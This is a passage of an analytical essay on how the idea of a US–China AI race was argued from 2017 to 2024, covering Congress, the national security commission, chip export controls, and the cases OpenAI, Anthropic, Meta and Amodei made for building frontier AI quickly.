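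| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip production, funding for one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | Number of experts, conference presentations | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Companies | Number of firms, investment, start-up funding | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Overall | | 17 | 33 |

By this index China had about half of America's capability. The obvious reply, which Baidu's chief operating officer Qi Lu made at the time, is that data matters most. Ding's figures show how much more it would have to matter. If data counts w times as much as each of the other drivers, the two countries are equal when

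20.0w + 48.5 = 5.5w + 124.6,

which makes w about 5.2. Someone could hold that view, but it is a strong one, and phone users are a crude measure of useful data.

Ding's index is weaker evidence against Schmidt's forecast than it looks, because it measures capability at only one point in time. China's share of the world's funding for AI start-ups rose from 11.3 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, when it passed the American share. Investment can vary a lot from year to year, and Ding warned of a boom and bust, but a country with half its rival's capability and much faster growth may well catch up.

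He also questioned whether one side's gain was the other's loss. Chinese investors backed 31 deals in American AI start-ups in 2017, up from 19 a year earlier, and American investors backed 20 in Chinese ones, up from 5. Researchers in the two countries wrote papers together, and Chinese companies bought American chips. In November 2018 he, Remco Zwetsloot and Helen Toner warned in Foreign Affairs of the dangers of "zero-sum thinking". Governments can cut such ties, however, as the White House did in September 2017 when it blocked a Chinese state-backed fund from buying an American chip company.

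In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated talk of an AI race as a danger separate from an actual race. They accepted that the talk reflected something real, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambitions. But they argued that people who believe they are in a race have a reason to neglect safety and governance, and that governments that believe it are more likely to come into conflict. This could be true even if Ding was wrong and China was about to catch up. In 2018 it was still a plausible prediction, and the best evidence for it would be a laboratory or ministry that had skipped a precaution because of what it believed about a rival.

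Elsa Kania, one of the plan's translators, objected to the arms-race label on different grounds in Defense One (2018). Companies do most AI research, and much of it is open and collaborative, so it doesn't fit the model of an arms race. But she thought the same openness made most attempts to ban or contain AI infeasible. By April 2018, 26 states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and she was skeptical that they would get one. Her argument therefore weakens both the case for racing and the case for the main alternative, an agreement. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that describing AI differently would encourage cooperation, but they would still need to answer Kania on how anyone could enforce it.

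### Did China's plan start the talk of a race?

China's plan may have set off the talk of a race. Transformer stresses Silicon Valley's role and says the biggest companies there promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted how often journalists wrote about AI as a competition, and their results help settle whether the plan came before the talk of a race.

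CSET's study *Mainframes* examined more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. It looked for descriptions of AI development as a race between two or more actors, from an "arms race" to a "battle for talent", and sorted them by whether the writer was explaining how the world is, arguing for a change in the status quo (which it called motivation), or criticizing the idea of a race. Explanation was the most common, but motivation and critique both grew. The number of articles describing AI as a competition rose over the period, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan.

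Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, repeated the exercise with 325 American news sources and found the same peak, followed by a decline and a plateau. The share was small throughout, and in 2020 the race frame appeared in 1.3 percent of articles about AI. But there were far more articles by then, and 728 of the 1,702 uses they found over nine years came from 2020. A regular reader would have seen the frame much more often after the plan than before it, even though its share of the coverage was below the peak.

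So the plan cannot have started the talk of an AI race, but it may have changed who was in it. The counts can't show whether it did, because CSET grouped rivalry between companies with rivalry between countries. Google was the organization that appeared most often in the larger study's competition articles. About 30 percent of the uses came from three press-release services, whose customers are mostly companies describing their own markets. Fear could have shifted from Google to China in these years without changing the total.

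The first study has other limits, and CSET called its findings provisional. Two of its three outlets specialize in defense and foreign policy, and one of them, Defense One, publishes many opinion pieces, where motivation and critique were most common. All the articles are in English, so the study can't show how Chinese officials talked to each other. It also leaves out speeches, hearings and private briefings, where an executive might make a case for funding.

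Washington's view of China was also hardening for reasons unrelated to AI. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026), a preprint that used a language model to classify more than 100,000 Chinese and American documents from 2001 to 2025, found that American uncertainty about China's intentions declined steadily. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* blames both governments for the zero-sum tone, including what they wrote in their national plans. Officials who already saw China as an adversary would have found the 2017 plan alarming, though others could have read it as industrial policy.

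CSET found that people in the United States who used the competition frame to call for action came most often from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. Those abroad came most often from the French and Russian governments.

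## Congress and the security commission, 2018–2022

In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, warned the Senate about Chinese competitors at a hearing on how Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch, who worried that Congress would overregulate, asked which new laws would help and which would not. According to the Senate's official record, Zuckerberg favored simple explanations of how companies use data and complete user control over posts. He also favored "special consent" for sensitive features such as face recognition, but said that American companies still had to be able to innovate in those areas, "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

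Zuckerberg named no Chinese company or product. A few minutes later, when Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether European privacy rules should apply in the United States, he replied that Facebook would introduce the consent and face-recognition controls in those rules worldwide, whatever Congress did. If Facebook could do that voluntarily and stay competitive, a law requiring the same of every company was unlikely to give China the lead. He may have feared a stricter law, but he did not describe one.

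Mark Zuckerberg had better evidence about the threat from Russia than about the one from China. He told Senator Dianne Feinstein that Facebook was in an "arms race" with Russian operatives, and he cited about 470 fake accounts from the 2016 election and more than 270 accounts and pages that Facebook had removed the week before. To counter the Russian threat, he planned to have more than 20,000 people working on security and content review, which would cost Facebook money. To counter the Chinese threat, he wanted Congress to leave companies like Facebook some freedom.

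### Counting AI in Congress

By the next summer, the argument had reached the presidential campaign. At the first Democratic debate, Pete Buttigieg warned that China could soon "run circles around us" in AI, and called for investment at home. In July, The Intercept, a left-leaning news site, complained that nobody had defined victory. It also asked why the United States should want to beat China at a technology that had helped Beijing control its people, and concluded that "second place sounds more than fine".

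*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) counted 486 bills and reports mentioning AI in the Congress that sat from January 2019 to January 2021, more than triple the total for the previous Congress. These were 173 bills, 70 committee reports and 243 reports from the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members.

Bloomberg Government produced these numbers with a keyword search, so a huge defense bill with one paragraph on AI counts as much as a bill entirely about AI, and a bill that died in committee counts as much as a law. McKinsey searched the Congressional Record, the transcript of what members say on the floor. It counted each event once, however many people spoke, and missed anyone who said only "AI". Neither search recorded whether a speaker mentioned China or wanted AI development to speed up or slow down.

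Keyword counts can be badly misleading. One put the Pentagon's 2021 request for AI research at $5.0 billion, but the Pentagon's own figure was $841 million. A count of policy papers from 42 think tanks, companies and other groups is a slightly better guide to what people cared about. In 2019 and 2020, international affairs and security was one of the three main topics, and ethics was mostly a secondary one. But a paper's topic doesn't show its position, and a paper on international security may argue against a race.

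### A commission to advance AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) gave the fullest official statement of the rival-state rationale in these years. Congress created it in the defense authorization act for 2019, and legislators and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose its 15 members, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. The other members included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, and senior AI executives from Microsoft and Google. These executives' companies sold computing to the government and could expect to benefit if it spent more on AI.

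The commission's mandate probably mattered at least as much as its membership. NSCAI's *The Final Report* quotes Congress's request for recommendations to "advance the development" of AI for national security. A commission with that assignment was unlikely to recommend going slower, whoever its members were.

In the *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that opened the NSCAI's March 2021 report, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". A later chapter, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, was more cautious. It said that the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead, but that the gap was closing quickly and China had "a reasonable chance" of overtaking the United States within a decade. These statements are compatible, since a country can be level in face recognition and behind overall, but The Washington Times quoted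 the one about a peer. The chapter was also milder than Schmidt's 2017 forecast that China would have caught up by then.

As evidence, the commission pointed to Chinese advances in language processing and face recognition, heavy investment, many respected papers, and Beijing's many AI plans. This shows that China was making a serious effort, but the commission's summary gives no figure for the gap or for how fast it was closing. The commission was clearer than most about the harm a Chinese lead would do. It wrote that "none of this would concern us from a national security perspective" if China were not run by a single-party authoritarian government that threatened American interests. Its objection therefore depended on who governs China and how, which is a better argument than a general dislike of coming second.

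Schmidt and Work also argued that the United States needed to deploy its own AI everywhere to defend itself against criminals and terrorists, who they expected would mount AI-powered cyberattacks and put AI in commercial drones. They added that AI was often open-source and "diffusing rapidly". That supports building defenses, but it also weakens their case for winning, because any lead would be short-lived.

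### What the commission wanted

The commission's largest requests were $40 billion for federal AI research, which Schmidt and Work called a "modest down payment", and about $35 billion for chip factories. Schmidt and Work envisioned hundreds of billions in federal spending over the following years. Civilian agencies had budgeted $1.5 billion for AI research in 2021, according to Zhang and colleagues, so $40 billion would have covered about 27 years at that rate.

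The commission also wanted the government to buy and use far more AI. Federal agencies spent $1.8 billion on unclassified AI contracts in 2020, about a quarter of one percent of their contract spending. The Pentagon accounted for $1.4 billion of the AI spending. The commission wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, meaning they would have the foundations in place to use AI widely. It thought the main obstacle was a lack of skilled people, and proposed a new academy for government technologists, a civilian reserve and easier immigration for skilled workers.

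The commission's third demand was for tighter export controls on the machines that make chips. It wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to adopt "presumptive denial" for the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. Under this policy, officials refuse an export license unless there is a special reason to grant it. A commission official justified the controls by saying that China was promoting authoritarianism around the world with technologies such as face recognition, and that "it boils down to semiconductors", according to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*.

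The commission also defined winning in chips as staying at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries, which an outsider could check. It gave no comparable test for when the United States would have won "the AI era".

Like Schmidt's remedies of 2017, many of these proposals made sense with or without a close rival. For example, the commission wanted to build chip factories partly because nearly all the most advanced chips came from a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles from China. Putting AI into weapons and intelligence work by a deadline is riskier. The commission discussed these risks in chapters on testing AI and on reducing the dangers of autonomous weapons.

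The commission also supported options other than racing. It opposed cutting all research and commercial ties with China, preferring what it called "targeted disentanglement", and wanted regular high-level talks with Beijing on AI and biotechnology. The talks were meant to find areas for cooperation on problems such as climate change, and to let each side raise concerns about particular uses of technology.

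The commission closed in October 2021. That month, Schmidt and the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, started a privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). In September 2022, SCSP wrote that the United States was "perilously and unwittingly close to ceding" its position.

### China as a reason not to break up Facebook

Technology companies also used China to argue against antitrust law. At the 2018 hearing, a photographer captured notes that Zuckerberg had brought in case a senator asked about breaking up Facebook. They included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, made the argument in public in May 2019. She said that people worried about the size and power of American technology companies, but that they also worried about Chinese companies, which were "not going to be broken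 up".

The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tighter regulation of big technology companies, has tracked the argument since then. In September 2021, while the House was considering several antitrust bills, a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google published a paper arguing that the bills would endanger national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a letter making a similar case. A week after the letter became public, Politico reported that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

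Those ties are a reason to check the officials' claims, but they don't make the claims false. Some were specific enough to check. The trade group warned that one bill would stop large American companies, but not their foreign rivals, from buying other companies, and that another could force American companies to share data with foreign entities. Congress could have fixed either problem by amending the bill. The broader claim, that America needs very large companies to stay ahead of China, is harder to defend. President Biden had rejected it in an executive order that July, declaring that the answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization".

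The security commission had also rejected part of the trade group's argument. Although the commission's members included executives from some of the largest technology companies, it called consolidation in the AI industry a threat to American competitiveness, because start-ups had "narrowing paths to growth" and a few companies were attracting the talent. Both groups saw China as the rival, but they took opposite views of concentration. Even if they agreed entirely about how close China was, they would still disagree about whether a few giants or many smaller companies innovate faster.

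By the time of the letter, Beijing had begun enforcing antitrust law more strictly against companies such as Alibaba, which also weakened Sandberg's comparison. She was still literally right, because Beijing fined these companies and did not break them up, but it was no longer plausible that Chinese giants faced no scrutiny. China had also built up a growing body of data-protection law since Zuckerberg's testimony, but in September 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce still cited a "global race with China" in criticizing a federal privacy bill. Chinese law does little to restrain the Chinese state, so he could have argued that Chinese companies still had an advantage in data. That argument requires evidence about what the companies can do under the new rules, and AI Now found the industry's claims about this "loosely backed".

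### Subsidies at home and controls abroad

In August 2022, Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which included $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, slightly more than the commission had requested. Companies that took the money had to agree not to expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. On October 7, the administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment used to make them.

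The October rules covered advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and the equipment for making advanced chips. They also covered some products made abroad with American technology, as Wilse-Samson explains in the online textbook *High Technology Competition*. Rasser (2023) told a congressional commission that Americans needed a license even to maintain or upgrade certain equipment already in China. The rules were meant to limit China's access to the chips and supercomputers used in its defense and surveillance technologies, according to CNAS (2023). The United States acted alone at first, but it needed Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their toolmakers too, and both had agreed to do so by the following April.

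The evidence that such controls could work was fairly good. Khan and Flynn (2020) had found that China made only about 2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment and could not replace the most important imports. Only two companies, ASML of the Netherlands and one in Japan, sold the lithography machines needed to make modern chips at scale. ASML was the only supplier of the most advanced kind, which was easier to verify than a country's overall position in AI.

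The goal changed around this time. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said at an SCSP event that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. The commission's target could be met, at least for a while, but a lead can always be larger, so Sullivan's goal gives no point at which the controls would have succeeded.

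American policy now had two parts, speeding up AI development at home and slowing it in China, and evidence for one often does not support the other.

| | Speeding up at home | Slowing China |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | CHIPS Act subsidies | October 2022 export controls |
| What must be true of China | It is close enough for extra American speed to matter | It can't make, smuggle or do without what it is denied |
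| What must be true of the US | More money or fewer rules produce faster progress | Its companies can bear the lost sales |
| Who else must cooperate | Hardly anyone | Japan, the Netherlands and other suppliers |

The two parts also interact. In the earlier example of pL − r, speed was worth 1 when slowing down had a 0.3 chance of forfeiting the lead. If export controls halve that chance, speed is worth −0.5. Anyone who believes the controls are working should therefore accept less risk for the sake of speed at home. If the controls are failing, the case for speed is stronger and the case for the controls is weaker. A person can consistently support both policies, but cannot consistently claim both that the controls have crippled China and that China is about to win.

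Some commentators expected the controls to cripple China. Mastanduno (2025) collects press descriptions of a "painful blow" that had "hobbled" its chip industry. By April 2026, the controls had kept the best chipmaking machines out of China, but Chinese companies were beginning to make near-frontier chips with older ones, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026). Fedasiuk and Torres expected Huawei to have millions of high-end chips from these older machines that year, and wanted tighter controls.

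Harrell (2024), a former White House official, anticipated this kind of problem. He told the same congressional commission that export controls should start narrow and expand as officials find gaps and workarounds, since a sudden broad ban on a country of China's size could do unforeseen damage. This is sensible, but it means that a gap in the controls can always be a reason to extend them. To learn whether they are worth keeping, someone has to say in advance how far behind China should be by a given date. (Washington later loosened some of the limits on chip sales, for reasons that had little to do with such a test.)

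### The commission's strongest evidence

The commission's defenders can point to three facts that even many of its critics accept, and each supports a different part of the policy.

Chinese state surveillance was extensive and well documented. The Intercept itself cited a Bloomberg report that it would soon be hard to go anywhere in Tianjin "without being watched". But faster AI development by American companies would not by itself reduce that surveillance. Surveillance is a better argument for denying Beijing the chips used for it, and the commission asked for controls aimed specifically at human rights abuses. The commission also feared that China would sell its surveillance methods abroad. Faster American progress might help with that problem if it gave other governments a better product to buy.

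Under its policy of military-civil fusion, Beijing wanted its armed forces to benefit from the work of civilian companies and universities. This policy is the strongest argument for export controls on the whole country. If an ordinary Chinese company may pass its chips to the army, American officials can't rely on refusing licenses only to military buyers.

China's rising research output is the best argument for building AI faster in the United States. China overtook the United States in the number of AI journal papers in 2017 and in its share of the world's citations to them in 2020. Zhang and colleagues add that the United States still had many more cited conference papers, which are generally cited more heavily than journal papers. In 2021, this evidence suggested that China was catching up but had not yet caught up, which is roughly what the commission wrote in its chapter on competition.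 The same data supported the commission's request on immigration. In 2019, 64 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities were international students, and about four in five of the foreign graduates in the United States stayed there.

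## How laboratories justified their own speed, 2023–2024

In early 2023, two leading laboratories explained why they were building a technology that they thought could be catastrophic. OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT three months earlier, published "Planning for AGI and beyond" on 24 February. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, published its own account on 8 March. Neither company based its case on China, although legislators had been talking about China for five years. By the end of 2024, the heads of both companies and of Meta had written about the need for democracies to lead.

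### Anthropic: safety research needs the best models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) contains an argument for working at the frontier, which has four premises:

1. AI that equals people at most intellectual work could arrive within about a decade. The computing used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and more computing reliably produced better models.
2. Nobody knows how to make such an AI reliably safe, and competition may lead companies or countries to deploy systems they can't trust.
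3. Researchers can do much of the necessary safety work only on very capable models.
4. Some organization that puts safety first must therefore have such models.

This is a weak form of the rival-laboratory rationale. Anthropic feared that developers who cared less about safety would win, but it did not name them, and its argument requires it to be near the front but not necessarily first. As an example of holding back, it said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for research, and begun to release it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

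The third and most specific premise is that some dangers might appear only in AI close to human level, and that some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, fail on small models. The premise would be false if findings from small models carried over to large ones, which Anthropic said was conceivable but did not believe. A critic could also accept the premise and reject the conclusion, because researchers could study a frontier model that somebody else built if they had access to it. Anthropic's strongest answer is that companies seldom let outsiders work on the internals of their best models.

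On the first premise, Anthropic wrote that it might prefer progress to take centuries, but had to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". That is reasonable for a bystander, but a company that trains frontier models influences how fast AI advances. Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, complained that the company discussed neither its founders' and funders' "enormous net incentives to accelerate" nor its effect on other laboratories.

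So the argument needs a fifth premise, that Anthropic's presence adds more safety than it costs in time. Suppose safety researchers have T years left before AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic makes the field more productive by a share g, but the competition it adds shortens the remaining time by a share h. The total amount of safety work rises only if

(1 + g)(1 − h) > 1, which means h < g / (1 + g).

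If Anthropic makes the field 25 percent more productive but shortens the time available by 20 percent, say from ten years to eight, it breaks even. Anthropic could reply that a year of work on nearly dangerous models is worth several years of earlier work, which would make the productivity gain larger. Nobody has measured either the gain or the lost time. But if a rival brought forward a release because of Claude, that would be evidence that the lost time was large, and Anthropic could have said in advance that it would count as such.

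Anthropic described a finding that would change its course. In what it called a pessimistic scenario, AI safety is essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic's job would become to prove this and "sound the alarm" so that the world could prevent dangerous AI. In a slightly milder case, it might support halting AI progress while safety research caught up. This limit on its case for building AI is more serious than most companies have published, but it would be very hard to tell when it had been reached. Anthropic itself warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful AI existed, and it concluded that everyone should act as if the pessimistic scenario might be true until there was enough evidence against it. A company that took this literally would need a way to detect that safety was unsolvable before it built very powerful AI.

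As a partial solution, Anthropic promised to commit publicly to building more capable models only if it could meet safety standards. It published such a policy that September, though it gave up part of the commitment in 2026. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat competing models on most common tests. The four premises allow releasing such a model but don't require it, since a model slightly behind the best would have served the research nearly as well. Money is a likelier reason to want the best model, and the company could fairly say that it needed revenue from customers to pay for the next one.

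### OpenAI: start early, while chips are scarce

OpenAI wrote that "many of us think" the safest combination is an early AGI and a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual passage from the first AGI to far more capable systems. It argued that an early start would make coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely, because there would be less of a compute overhang, or unused computing power that could allow a sudden jump. A slow takeoff would leave more time to solve safety problems and adapt. The journalist Garrison Lovely later quoted these claims against the company (Lovely, in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*).

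If the first AGI needs four fifths of the world's suitable chips, its owner can expand it by only a quarter before someone has to make more. But if chips have accumulated for years and it needs only 1 percent of them, it can become a hundred times bigger as fast as its owner can acquire the rest.

Hadshar and Lintz, in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, added a premise that OpenAI had left out. Giving up time before takeoff to gain time during it makes sense only if the time during takeoff is more valuable. This is plausible because researchers could then study the dangerous systems directly. Someone who expects safety to require decades of theory would reject this premise.

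A reader raised another problem in a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's post, pointing out that nobody was yet spending as much on computing as they could. An AGI built very soon would therefore have a large overhang, because there would be plenty of room to scale it up. Anthropic supplied evidence that spending could grow two weeks after OpenAI's post, when it wrote that training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. Another reader answered that OpenAI must have meant that after a ten-year delay AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. This reading is fair, but it compares racing with a complete stop, and most proposals to go slower are milder.

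When a laboratory uses up today's chips, it also gives manufacturers a reason to make more, so hurrying may only postpone the overhang. According to Lovely, AI companies wanted so many chips in 2023 that the value of Nvidia, which designs most of them, passed $1 trillion.

The claim about coordination was the weakest. One LessWrong reader found it possible in principle but thought ChatGPT had made coordination worse by intensifying the race, and suspected that OpenAI was rationalizing what Altman wanted to do anyway. That suspicion is hard to test, but another reader countered that OpenAI said it had postponed GPT-4's release to reduce acceleration, which a company that simply wanted AGI as early as possible would not do.

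OpenAI also wrote that it might at some point be important for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased the computing used for new models, and that projects would probably need to slow down together "at critical junctures". By OpenAI's own reasoning, a limit on training would leave chips idle and enlarge the overhang unless it also covered chip production. Hadshar and Lintz make this point about a moratorium on large training runs. OpenAI did not explain how it would reconcile slowing down with its concern about an overhang.

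In "Planning for AGI and Beyond", OpenAI promised to change its release plans significantly if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for example if releases were "accelerating an unsafe race". It did not specify a figure or event that would show this had happened. Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared the post to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do whatever environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat.

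### The plan to make chips plentiful

On 8 February 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about greatly increasing the world's capacity to make chips. The famous $7 trillion figure came from one unnamed person, who said the project might require $5 trillion to $7 trillion, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars To Reshape Business of Chips*. A month earlier, the Journal's sources had put the figure at $8 billion to $10 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeking up to $7T for chip venture* (2024). Fortune (2024) calculated that $7 trillion was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023.

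In March, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had never said he was raising $7 trillion. He still thought people should be investing heavily to make much more compute, which he said might become "the most precious commodity in the world". About six minutes later, he returned to the overhang argument, repeating that an early AGI with a slow takeoff was the safest combination (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*).

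Lovely and Alexander both thought Altman was contradicting himself. In *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion*, Alexander explained why some people who worried about safety had accepted OpenAI's argument. If laboratories always build the best AI that existing chips allow, AI can improve only about as fast as the chip supply grows, which is normally slow. An enormous investment in chip factories would remove that limit. He concluded that OpenAI's interest in safety was genuine, "but only insofar as that’s compatible with scaling up AI as fast as possible".

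A commenter who worked on AI chips gave the best reply, on the LessWrong version of Lovely's essay. The commenter argued that an overhang consists of idle chips. If every new chip goes straight into an AI cluster, developers see what each increase in scale does and can find problems along the way. The danger would come if people ignored AI for 20 years while computing became 256 times cheaper, and $7 trillion worth of hardware then cost $27 billion. The commenter added that chips designed for today's models might not be able to run a very different and more dangerous one.

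Another commenter replied that we should compare a world with Altman's factories to one without them, and that the world with the factories has more chips of every kind. This seems correct. A chip answering customers' questions is in use, but its owner can switch it to something else in an afternoon.

A rough calculation shows when the reply works. Let K be the world's stock of suitable chips and R the number needed to build the first AGI, so that K/R measures the overhang. Alexander's estimates, which he calls very rough, are that computing capacity grows tenfold every five years and that better algorithms cut the number of chips needed about tenfold over the same period. K/R then grows about a hundredfold in five years, or about 2.5-fold a year. A sudden fivefold increase in K from new factories would raise K/R as much as about 1.75 years of waiting.

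If only a shortage of chips is holding back AGI, it arrives when K/R reaches a certain level. The new factories bring that date forward by about 1.75 years and leave the overhang at arrival unchanged. If AGI instead requires a new idea, the factories don't change the date, but the overhang is five times larger when the idea comes. Altman can therefore defend his consistency if he believes that chips are the bottleneck. Even then, the world has about 1.75 fewer years to prepare, and the factories keep producing chips during the takeoff that he wanted to be slow.

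The plan removes most of what made the overhang argument reassuring, though calling it a flat contradiction goes too far. Waiting always increases K/R, so the argument supports building AI quickly however many spare chips there are. The only restraint it implies is avoiding sudden additions to the chip supply. Altman wanted to make such an addition and did not explain publicly why the restraint no longer applied. He may have thought that someone else would build the factories anyway. Lovely later commented on LessWrong that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

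### One week in July 2024

OpenAI's 2023 post included a brief rationale based on rival states. It warned that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could do grievous harm to the world, and that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead could do that too". Altman made the second danger the main subject of his Washington Post op-ed of 25 July 2024. GZERO Media observed that his argument was not new but that his requests were more detailed than before.

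The first of his four requests was better security, so that "our coalition maintains the lead in current and future models", as quoted in Lockwood's *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*. Axios reported that he also argued for infrastructure, saying that early investment in fiber-optic cable and other broadband had kept the United States at the center of the digital revolution for decades. He thought data centers and power plants would do the same for AI. The comparison supports building them, but it describes a long commercial advantage, and building broadband a year late does not put a country under another's rule.

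Three of his premises could have turned out to be false. The first was that authoritarian governments could catch up. His evidence was their willingness to spend enormous amounts, which shows effort more than progress. The second was that speed would keep the coalition ahead, but speed does not protect against theft, the danger he put first. The last was that no third option existed, which a verifiable agreement with China would disprove. The op-ed also gives no point at which the race would end, because the coalition must keep its lead in all future models.

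None of the four requests was a condition for slowing down, either, although in 2023 OpenAI had mentioned outside audits and agreed limits on computing. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for mandatory safety rules, made a similar complaint the same day in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024). It agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but said that he fell short of addressing the whole problem. His choice of enemy was also somewhat awkward, because he had reportedly approached the government of the Emirates, a federation of monarchies, for money that winter.

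Two days before the op-ed, Mark Zuckerberg had published a letter that also treated China as the rival but argued for the opposite policy. Meta was releasing Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run, including people in China. Zuckerberg argued that keeping American models secret would not keep them from China, because China was good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies could not protect one. He said secrecy would therefore leave leading models in the hands of a few big companies and America's adversaries, while start-ups and universities went without. He thought America's strength was open, decentralized innovation, and that the country should build on this and have its companies work closely with the government.

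Altman and Zuckerberg agreed that the laboratories were vulnerable to theft, but Altman wanted to improve their security and Zuckerberg thought that was hopeless. Evidence could have settled the disagreement. Zuckerberg's main premise would have failed if a few laboratories had become secure enough to resist a determined government, and Altman's first request, for better security, would have been pointless if China had stolen every leading model within weeks of its completion.

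Zuckerberg's argument also depends on theft being nearly certain and fast. Suppose a Chinese group has a 0.7 chance of stealing a given model and needs six months to do it. Publishing the model raises the group's chance of getting it to 1, removes the delay, and gives the model to every other group too. That may still be worthwhile if American start-ups gain enough, but then their gain is the main reason to publish, and the futility of secrecy is only a supporting point. In November, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for possible military use. The report shows that open release had a downside, though the model was an old one, and it can't show whether the researchers would otherwise have stolen something better.

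Altman and Zuckerberg each favored a policy that suited his company. OpenAI sold access to its models and had the most to lose from free ones. Zuckerberg wrote that selling access was not Meta's business, so publishing Llama cost it little revenue. Six years after telling the Senate that privacy rules could let Chinese competitors get ahead, he again argued that America needed to let his company do what it preferred in order to compete with China. The same could be said of Altman, though this doesn't make either man wrong.

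### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Most of it is about the good AI could do, for example in medicine and in poor countries. But he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy or peace by itself, since it could also improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy".

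Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only for a time. It would protect its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the advantage to become militarily superior, and meanwhile share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support. In the end its isolated opponents would do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. (He defended the part about chips at length after DeepSeek's releases in January 2025.)

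Amodei's argument for outpacing rival states was the most complete that any laboratory head had published by then. He stated what the lead was for, and in his account the race ends when the adversary accepts the deal it is offered. He also combined speed at home with export controls, so he did not have to claim that speed alone would decide the outcome.

Amodei's strategy requires the coalition's lead to last longer than it takes to turn better AI into military superiority. If the coalition is a year ahead and its armed forces need three years to adopt new technology, the strategy fails even if the coalition never falls behind. Amodei could answer that powerful AI would shorten those three years, but it would do the same for the second-placed country. Controls must also produce a large gap, so a Chinese model close to the best American one would count against the plan, at least until tighter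 controls had a chance to work. Amodei did not estimate how far behind China was or how large an advantage would be enough.

The hardest premise to defend is that the adversary would accept. A government that hears its rivals are seeking military superiority has more to fear from losing the race, so, as in the stag hunt, it needs more trust before it will pause. Beijing might take the bargain, but it might also race harder, or threaten force while the two sides were still roughly equal. The offer of shared benefits is meant to prevent this, but Beijing would have to believe the offer while the coalition was denying it chips.

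The strategy is also in tension with what Amodei's company had written 19 months earlier. In 2023 Anthropic listed competition between nations as a danger because it might lead them to deploy AI they could not trust. Amodei now recommended that one group of nations scale quickly. The two positions are compatible if a race is inevitable and the only choice is who leads it, but he cited no new fact about China that would explain the change in emphasis. As with Altman, a difference in audience may explain some of the change. Anthropic wrote its 2023 text mainly for people who wondered why a company worried about AI would build it, while the 2024 essay addressed readers who wondered what the technology was good for.

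### OpenAI's mission in its tax returns

OpenAI's nonprofit has had to describe its mission in its public tax return every year. In 2026 the programmer Simon Willison compared the wordings. The table lists the returns in which the substance changed.

| Return for | Mission |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole, free of any need for financial return; help the world build safe AI; share plans and capabilities openly |
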